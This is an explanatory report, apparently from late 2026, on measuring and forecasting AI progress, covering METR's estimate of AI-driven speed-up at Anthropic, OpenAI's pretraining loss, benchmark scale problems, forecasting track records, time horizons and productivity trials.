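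Comparing the labs' trends could help show whether the bend comes from the tests or from a new training method. If it comes from the tests, each lab's trend should steepen when its models reach the same level, even if the labs get there a year apart. If it comes from a new training method, each lab's trend should steepen when the lab adopted the method, whatever level its models had reached.

### Anthropic since October 2025

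From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's report, published on November 5, relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Todd's best guess is that AECI gives more weight to agentic coding and less to mathematics than the ECI does.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. That baseline starts around Epoch AI's 2024 break, so any new speed-up came on top of the earlier one.

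The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Before METR added new unreleased models, the estimate was 1.7, which Anthropic had reported in its technical document for Haiku 5.5. The newsletter thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that capability had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise improved at the same pace as before.

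Estimates were even less certain when Mythos Preview was the newest data point. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a range of 1.86 to 4.28 for the speed-up on Anthropic's index at that stage. The later models make it less likely that one lucky result explains the whole speed-up.

However, including unreleased models can exaggerate recent progress if analysts date them differently from older models. Suppose a lab improves steadily and always releases a model four months after training it. If analysts dated its old models by release and its newest ones by the end of training, the lab would seem to have made 16 months of progress in the past 12. This error could explain the rise from 1.7 to 1.9, but not the 1.7 itself.

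**What caused the speed-up?** METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Its researchers roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the causes simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than working alone.

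In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported much larger effects, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Two other explanations are more ordinary. The first is that Anthropic may have spent unusually heavily on one generation of models. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a much larger model, and no company can repeat a fivefold increase every few months. METR's finding about compute is evidence against this being the main cause by October. The second explanation is human work. Anthropic attributed the jump at Mythos to it, without giving details, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large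 role in late 2025.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Suppose the frontier moves a steady 15 points a year. A lab that gains only 12 points a year falls six points behind in two years. If it makes up those six points in the third year, it gains 21 points that year, 1.75 times its earlier rate, even though the frontier has not sped up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But catching up can't explain gains made after a lab has reached the frontier, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's public models were at or near the top of the ECI.

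Outsiders can't test these explanations properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing parts, including the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, which readers would need to judge the role of spending.

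Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence, so readers are relying on a judgement that was uncertain even among people who saw the full data.

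### OpenAI's prediction loss

Later in November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* added evidence from a second lab, based on prediction loss rather than test scores. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models on part of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The models had just finished pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text, and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

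GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of L gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−L, which is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

Most of the improvement in loss after GPT-4 was recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but had nearly the same loss, and that loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

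Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead. Under them, steady growth in compute removes a roughly constant share of the avoidable loss each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. If avoidable loss starts at 0.40 and falls by 20% a year, it drops by 0.08 in the first year and 0.064 in the second.

The loss record can't confirm the 2024 speed-up. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower loss, so loss barely changed in the years when reasoning models greatly raised benchmark scores. The record does support a speed-up in 2026, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. But OpenAI's explanation differs from METR's account of Anthropic. OpenAI attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design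 of its latest models.

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. The published figures would then understate the progress made in the slow years. If loss really fell by 0.13 over those years instead of 0.08, METR's sevenfold ratio would be closer to four.

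The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. The set of held-out code is small. Other labs can help check the measure by using the same text and tokenizer. Microsoft has done so with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

### Capability has no natural unit

Benchmark scores can show that progress doubled only if a point gained this year represents as much improvement as a point gained two years ago. A thermometer meets this condition, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 31. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) argues that most benchmarks don't, because when many tasks are about equally difficult, a small improvement at that level causes a big jump in the score.

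Suppose the best models of three successive years have capabilities of 1.60, 2.15 and 2.70 on Ho and colleagues' scale. They all take the same test, which has a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3. The formula that relates the scale to METR's results gives their time horizons.

| Year | Capability | Test score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 23% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2.15 | 61% | 29 minutes |
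| 3 | 2.70 | 89% | 218 minutes |

Capability rises by 0.55 each year, so progress looks steady. The score rises by 38 points and then by 28, so progress seems to be slowing. The time horizon rises by 25 minutes and then by 189, so progress seems to be speeding up sharply. On a harder test, with a difficulty of 3, the same models would score 1.5%, 7% and 29%, and anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that progress was accelerating.

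The even steps in the capability column come from an assumption about the shape of the score curve. On an S-shaped curve, the step from 50% to 88% is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, it is only 1.65 times as large. Both shapes fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

Lizka is less concerned about time horizons, because hours are a real quantity. *General capability* also disputes this. It gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. If capability is instead measured in doublings of the horizon, the update added 1.3, compared with more than six between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

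The essay suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might answer in an hour a question that would take a beginner weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If so, exponential growth in time horizons may reflect this relationship between difficulty and time as much as it reflects AI progress. Hours are still useful for judging what work a model can take over, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

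### Which claims survive a change of scale?

Any sensible scale ranks better models above worse ones, so the choice of scale doesn't affect claims that depend only on order. These include which model holds the record, when a model first passed a given level, and how many months one lab took to match another.

Comparing rates of progress over the same range of scores is also safe. If one group of models took 18 months to climb from 23% to 61% on a test and another group took nine, the second group was twice as fast on any scale that ranks the scores in the same order. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, but that comparison is safe only over the levels both groups covered, which excludes anything above the best non-reasoning model.

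The choice of scale can explain a gradual curve more easily than a sudden break. Stretching a scale smoothly changes the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ECI rose 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. To make those rates equal, a new scale would have to make each point above the level the frontier had reached that month worth about half as much as a point below it. That would be a strange coincidence unless the tests changed at that level, so the argument about new benchmarks is the most serious challenge to the 2024 finding.

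In practice, nobody can measure the slopes right at the break. At 15 points a year, a month of progress is 1.25 points, which is less than the two points by which a single model's ECI can change when Epoch AI updates the index. Researchers need about a year of data on each side of the break, and over that long a period the choice of scale matters again.

The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one is more fragile, because the latest models have reached levels that no earlier model did. Suppose the example had a fourth year, in which capability rose twice as fast, by 1.10, to 3.80. The test score would go from 89% to 99.5%, so the yearly gain would fall from an average of 33 points to about 11. The time horizon would go from under four hours to 210 hours, and the yearly gain in minutes would be more than 100 times the earlier average. "Twice as fast" is true only in the index's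 units. A reader can safely conclude that Anthropic's models improved faster than the old trend on that index predicted, but not that their usefulness grew twice as fast.

The fall in OpenAI's loss is stronger evidence of acceleration. A new scale would cancel the sevenfold acceleration only if it treated a given reduction in loss as worth a seventh as much in 2026 as in earlier years. OpenAI instead expects each further reduction to matter more as loss approaches the floor set by text that is impossible to predict. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's models began to improve much faster at predicting code in 2026, but there is no agreed unit for measuring the resulting gain in capability.

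## How well do benchmark trends forecast?

People who chart benchmark scores often want to predict when a model will be able to do something, such as finish a month-long software project. They usually do this by extending a trend in one benchmark's scores, in a combined index or in time horizons. Since 2021, such forecasts have predicted too little progress more often than too much, but few of them have reached their target dates.

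### Three ways to extend a trend

**Extending a score curve** means fitting an S-shaped curve to a benchmark's past scores and reading later scores off it. The forecaster must assume that capability rises steadily and that the benchmark's ceiling is known. In that case ln(S/(1 − S)), where S is the score as a fraction of the ceiling, rises in a straight line.

The method is weakest when scores are low. Suppose the best model scores 2% one year and 5% the next. The line then reaches 50% about three years later. With a first score of 3%, it would take five and a half years, and with 1%, less than two. A one-point difference, which is about two questions on a test as long as GPQA Diamond, could therefore move the date by a year or more. Ho and colleagues credit Owen (2024) with the general point that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

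**Extending a combined index** avoids this problem, because at least one benchmark in the index is usually on the steep part of its curve. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year and projected a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. This assumes that the trend stays linear and that a unit represents the same difference in capability as new tests replace old ones. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scores may only be able to rank models, in which case a trend's being straight on an index is no particular reason to expect it to continue.

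Ho and colleagues also had to use their conversion to time horizons far beyond the data behind it to describe what a model at 4.4 could do. Their forecast was a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, so the central forecast is more than a year of full-time work. The conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.1 units changes the time horizon by about 45%.

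**Extending a time horizon** gives a date directly. If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a target H after

months = d × log₂(H/h)

The horizon must double five times to grow from five hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes 35 months if it doubles every seven months and 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

This method assumes that the doubling time is constant and that a month-long task is harder than a day-long one in the same way that a day-long task is harder than an hour-long one. Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, questions the second assumption in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Most software projects that take many months can be split into pieces of a few weeks, so a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length by dividing the work among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't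 fully work, but to the extent that it does, horizons would grow much faster than any steady trend.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had built. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each question carried a $5,000 prize pool.

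*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of their predictions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower than expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

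The timing exaggerates the miss on MATH. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. One day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. The record on a single benchmark can stay flat for a year and then jump, which a smooth curve cannot predict.

Carelessness doesn't explain the miss either. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate prediction of the 2026 MATH score. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3%.

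Some forecasters did better the next year. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low. In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong general records at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024. They had missed the result that had just raised it to 50%.

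Steinhardt had also written down which improvements he expected to produce the gains. Most of them happened, but he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. The contest's rules also affected the result. The paper that set the 69.6% record described another method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded.

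### Compute or calendar dates?

Owen predicted scores from training compute. Because developers often train small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, he adjusted each model's compute to the minimum that could have achieved the same prediction loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts based on this adjusted compute with forecasts based on release dates.

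They predicted scores directly from each, and also in two steps. In the two-step versions, a straight line predicts a measure of general capability, and an S-shaped curve converts that into a benchmark score. The capability measure was either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the main common factor in its scores on other benchmarks. They fitted each method to the older of 38 models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

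| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts started from release dates, perhaps because dates also reflect improvements in training methods. Few of the models set records, so small differences between the forecasting methods mean little. Forecasters still had a practical reason to prefer dates, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

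A forecast based only on dates does not account for changes in the causes of progress. If a lab doubled or halved its spending on compute, the forecast would stay the same.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. Around the same time, 421 people predicted end-of-2025 scores in a survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later compared their predictions with the results. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts.

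| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend and the survey both predicted too high a score for SWE-bench Verified and far too low a score for Cybench. Of the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

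Faulty tasks may explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the forecasts. OpenAI's audit implied that a model without prior knowledge of the tasks could score at most 83.6%, which is below both forecasts. Epoch AI doubts this explanation because the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. However, some of those models may have remembered the fixes, so their combined total doesn't show that a model without that knowledge could reach 87%.

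The trend forecast for RE-Bench looks worse than it was, because it was for a simple scaffold and the score of 1.13 comes from only five of the seven problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the same method forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. A forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold can therefore look right or wrong depending on which result someone compares it with.

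The survey's respondents were mostly followers of one AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group predicted too little progress on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly too little on two of them. They underestimated revenue by more, forecasting a combined annualised $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

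### Time horizons in 2026

Cotra came third among the 421. On January 14, 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

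Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure them.

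In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours would become about 35 by the end of December, which is within Cotra's January range and far below the March guess. On these figures, the January forecast was better, though Cotra had abandoned it.

The verdict depends on the tasks, though, because METR measured the 27-hour horizon on a new set. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 75 hours by late November. Either the February estimate was too high or models have shorter horizons on the new tasks. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like the old ones, so it may have been less wrong than it looks.

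Forecasts of the pace of progress have also tended to be too low. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown, perhaps to a doubling time of seven months by the end of 2026, but it had not appeared by November. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, whereas METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic. However, extrapolations of benchmark trends have been too optimistic about real work, as Naam argues.

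### The same data with a different curve

A forecast can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve instead of an exponential one to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. It typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

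That comparison favours the S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined it. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same at five minutes as at three hours. The S-shaped curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and offer their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

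METR rejected S-shaped fits because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Suppose three measurements, taken at equal intervals, give horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours. An S-shaped curve through them has no ceiling, because it is an exponential. If the last measurement were 3.8 hours, the ceiling would be 20 hours, and if it were 3.5 hours, the ceiling would be 8 hours. METR's uncertainty about a single horizon is usually much larger than the difference between 3.5 and 4 hours.

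An S-shaped curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so a curve that was steepest then would have a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 was already above that in December 2025, at 289 minutes, although its interval started at 110. Opus 4.6 reached about 720 minutes in February, with an interval that started at 318. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, though METR considers measurements at that level unreliable.

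The seven-month exponential was also too low, but by less. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it gives about six and a half hours for February 2026, which is roughly half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but within its interval.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which an AI's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-shaped curve. They prove that the product of several such curves, levelling off one after another, can look exponential until the last one flattens. Their fit put the steepest point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The fitted horizon stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

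This version has also forecast badly. If the horizon of the last model in their data had kept doubling every seven months, as METR's trend implies, it would reach only about six hours in July 2026. METR had estimated twice that for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. METR's November update showed no levelling off either. Growth may still flatten at some higher level, as Ge and colleagues expect if there is no further breakthrough, but a curve fitted to past horizons can't predict when the next breakthrough will come.

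### Gaps in the record

A review from the think tank RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated forecasters are. Researchers can still check whether the data behind a forecast support it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) does this for public evidence up to August 12, 2026. The audit covers 62 systems that Costa selected, so its percentages describe only that sample.

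Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. A forecast of how much compute a month-long horizon will require therefore rests on seven models that a few developers released over a few years. That is too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods.

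Part of this gap comes from how Costa built the sample. METR's update log lists horizons for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa used only horizons from version 1.1 of METR's test, a restriction that presumably excluded these models. Adding them would bring the sample above seven models but mix two versions of the test.

METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample (73%). These results share tasks, human times and methods, so they can share errors. For example, if METR's human times were all double the true values, a forecast date would be one doubling time too early. More results from METR would narrow the forecast's confidence interval without correcting the date. An independent group with its own tasks could expose the error.

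### Joining two versions of a test

When an evaluator replaces a test, a long trend continues only if someone can convert old results into new ones. Costa fitted a line to the seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, switching to the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so by this estimate one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

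Revising a benchmark can move a forecast date by months, even if no model has changed. On the old version, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, so five doublings would take 825 days. At 1.206 times that rate, they would take 684 days, nearly five months less.

The estimate depends heavily on two old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists both horizons for seven models, and the same calculation on those figures gives a β of 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57%, β drops to 1.03. So the new version may have widened the gap between GPT-4 and the 2025 models while barely changing the gaps among the newer ones. In that case, a forecast fitted only to recent models would need much less correction, but five models are too few to be sure.

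An analyst who joins MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, could find no distortion or a very large one, depending on how they express the scores. Across six models tested on both, Costa got a slope of 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with the logarithm of the score.

More shared models would help. The standard error of the slope is roughly

SE = σ/(s√n)

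where σ is the scatter of the models around the line, s is the spread of their old scores and n is the number of models. For METR's seven models, it is about 0.072. To have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need a standard error about 2.9 times smaller than the distortion. For a distortion of 10%, that means about 0.034, less than half the present value. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, they would need more than four times as many models. Costa puts the number at 31 for METR's test and 23 for the MMLU pair, whose models lie somewhat closer to their line. With the six or seven models available, researchers can reliably detect only distortions of about 25%.

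In the example of five doublings, a 10% distortion would move the date by about two and a half months. That error is small for a forecast several years ahead but serious for a claim that progress sped up this year.

Measuring 31 models on both versions would be slow. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. If evaluators chose models whose old scores were twice as spread out, they would need only a quarter as many for the same precision. They would have to test the weakest of these on the new version before developers withdrew them.

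## What do costlier measurements show that benchmarks miss?

A forecast built on benchmark scores can only predict future scores. It can't show whether a model will get an easy question right every time, produce work an expert would accept, or save anyone time. Researchers have begun to measure these things directly. Measurements closer to real work tend to cost more, and they make it harder to compare different labs' models.

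### Asking an easy question more than once

The smallest step beyond an ordinary benchmark is to repeat each question and vary its details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) did this with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. Of the 18 models tested, the best five scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

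On 544 questions, a score of 97% means about 16 mistakes, and 86% means about 76 questions that the model could not answer dependably. So a typical top model answered at least 60 questions correctly only some of the time. The two scores would have been equal if its mistakes had always fallen on the same questions. If they had fallen at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have answered 86% of the questions correctly five times in a row (0.97⁵).

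Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Letting models use more tokens would therefore do little to prevent most of these mistakes.

This kind of test is still cheap. A program can score it, and it costs as much as running a static benchmark once for each try. But questions that a model has already got wrong are not a fair sample of everyday questions, so the result doesn't mean that the best models fail one easy request in seven. The score also falls with every extra try. A model that passes each independent try 97% of the time passes ten in a row only 74% of the time, so evaluators can compare two consistency scores only if both are based on the same number of tries.

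### Tasks without an answer key

Some tasks have no right answer that a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

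The same update gave the best public models time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model can evidently complete a program that would take a skilled person three working days but still be bad at deciding what is worth testing.

Models are getting better at designing tests, though. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best rating was "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since no design was useful. Nobody can convert these two ratings into a doubling time, because nobody knows how much skill separates them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

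Expert scoring is also slow. If two experts each spent an hour on every design, scoring 20 designs from each of ten models would take 400 hours of expert time, and the results would still be imprecise. If none of a model's 20 designs were useful, its true share of useful designs could be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would produce no useful designs in 20 attempts about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Another panel might also use a different standard for what counts as useful.

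### Do programmers work faster with AI?

A controlled trial can show whether a model helps people, even if the model can't do their work alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers allowed or forbade AI at random. The programmers therefore could not save the easy tasks for the AI, so a difference in average time would show the tools' effect.

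In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Few people would have guessed this slowdown from the benchmarks of the time. The programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, while the tasks in the trial averaged two hours. But METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to a project. These programmers knew their code very well and had to check and correct the model's output to meet their projects' standards, so a model that matched a newcomer could still slow them down.

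METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, so 246 two-hour tasks would have cost about $74,000 in pay. The study produced one estimate with a wide margin of error, and it covered 16 programmers and a set of tools that developers soon replaced.

METR then ran a second trial with newer tools. Its raw estimates were that AI cut working time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models materially speed up programmers, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

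One reason the study may underestimate the speedup from AI is that some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25% of the total time. But if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, to avoid doing the others without AI, the researchers will estimate that it saves no time.

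Many programmers also now run several agents at once. If three tasks would each take an hour by hand, a programmer with three agents might finish all three in the same hour. Timing each task separately would then show no saving, even though the programmer's output had tripled.

METR has been looking for alternatives, including automated analysis of the records coding agents produce. These records are plentiful, but they don't show how long the same programmer would have taken without AI. Researchers have to estimate that time, and the first trial showed how badly programmers can misjudge it.

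### Success on real work inside the labs

AI labs have the most records of this kind, and in September 2026 OpenAI began publishing results from its own. Its researchers give tasks to coding agents as part of their work. OpenAI uses another AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

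The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Tasks completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
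| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Some of the spread may come from differences in task length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing serving code. Even so, a lab that knew only the average would badly misjudge which tasks it could hand over to a model.

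OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, 2026). For example, suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates in the table. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in the model. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which could hide some of the models' improvement.

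In that report OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and 28 of those succeeded. The published rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the outcomes of the other 40.

The agents can be useful despite their low rate of unaided success. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher can fix a day's work with one correction, the agent has still saved most of the day. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

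Google published a similar chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, but it covers only one period, so it shows no trend. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives other figures from Google's safety report. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Staff delegated 7.5% of code changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September, when people still had to edit the other 88%.

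Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. Its internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. METR, by contrast, estimated a rough doubling for Anthropic.

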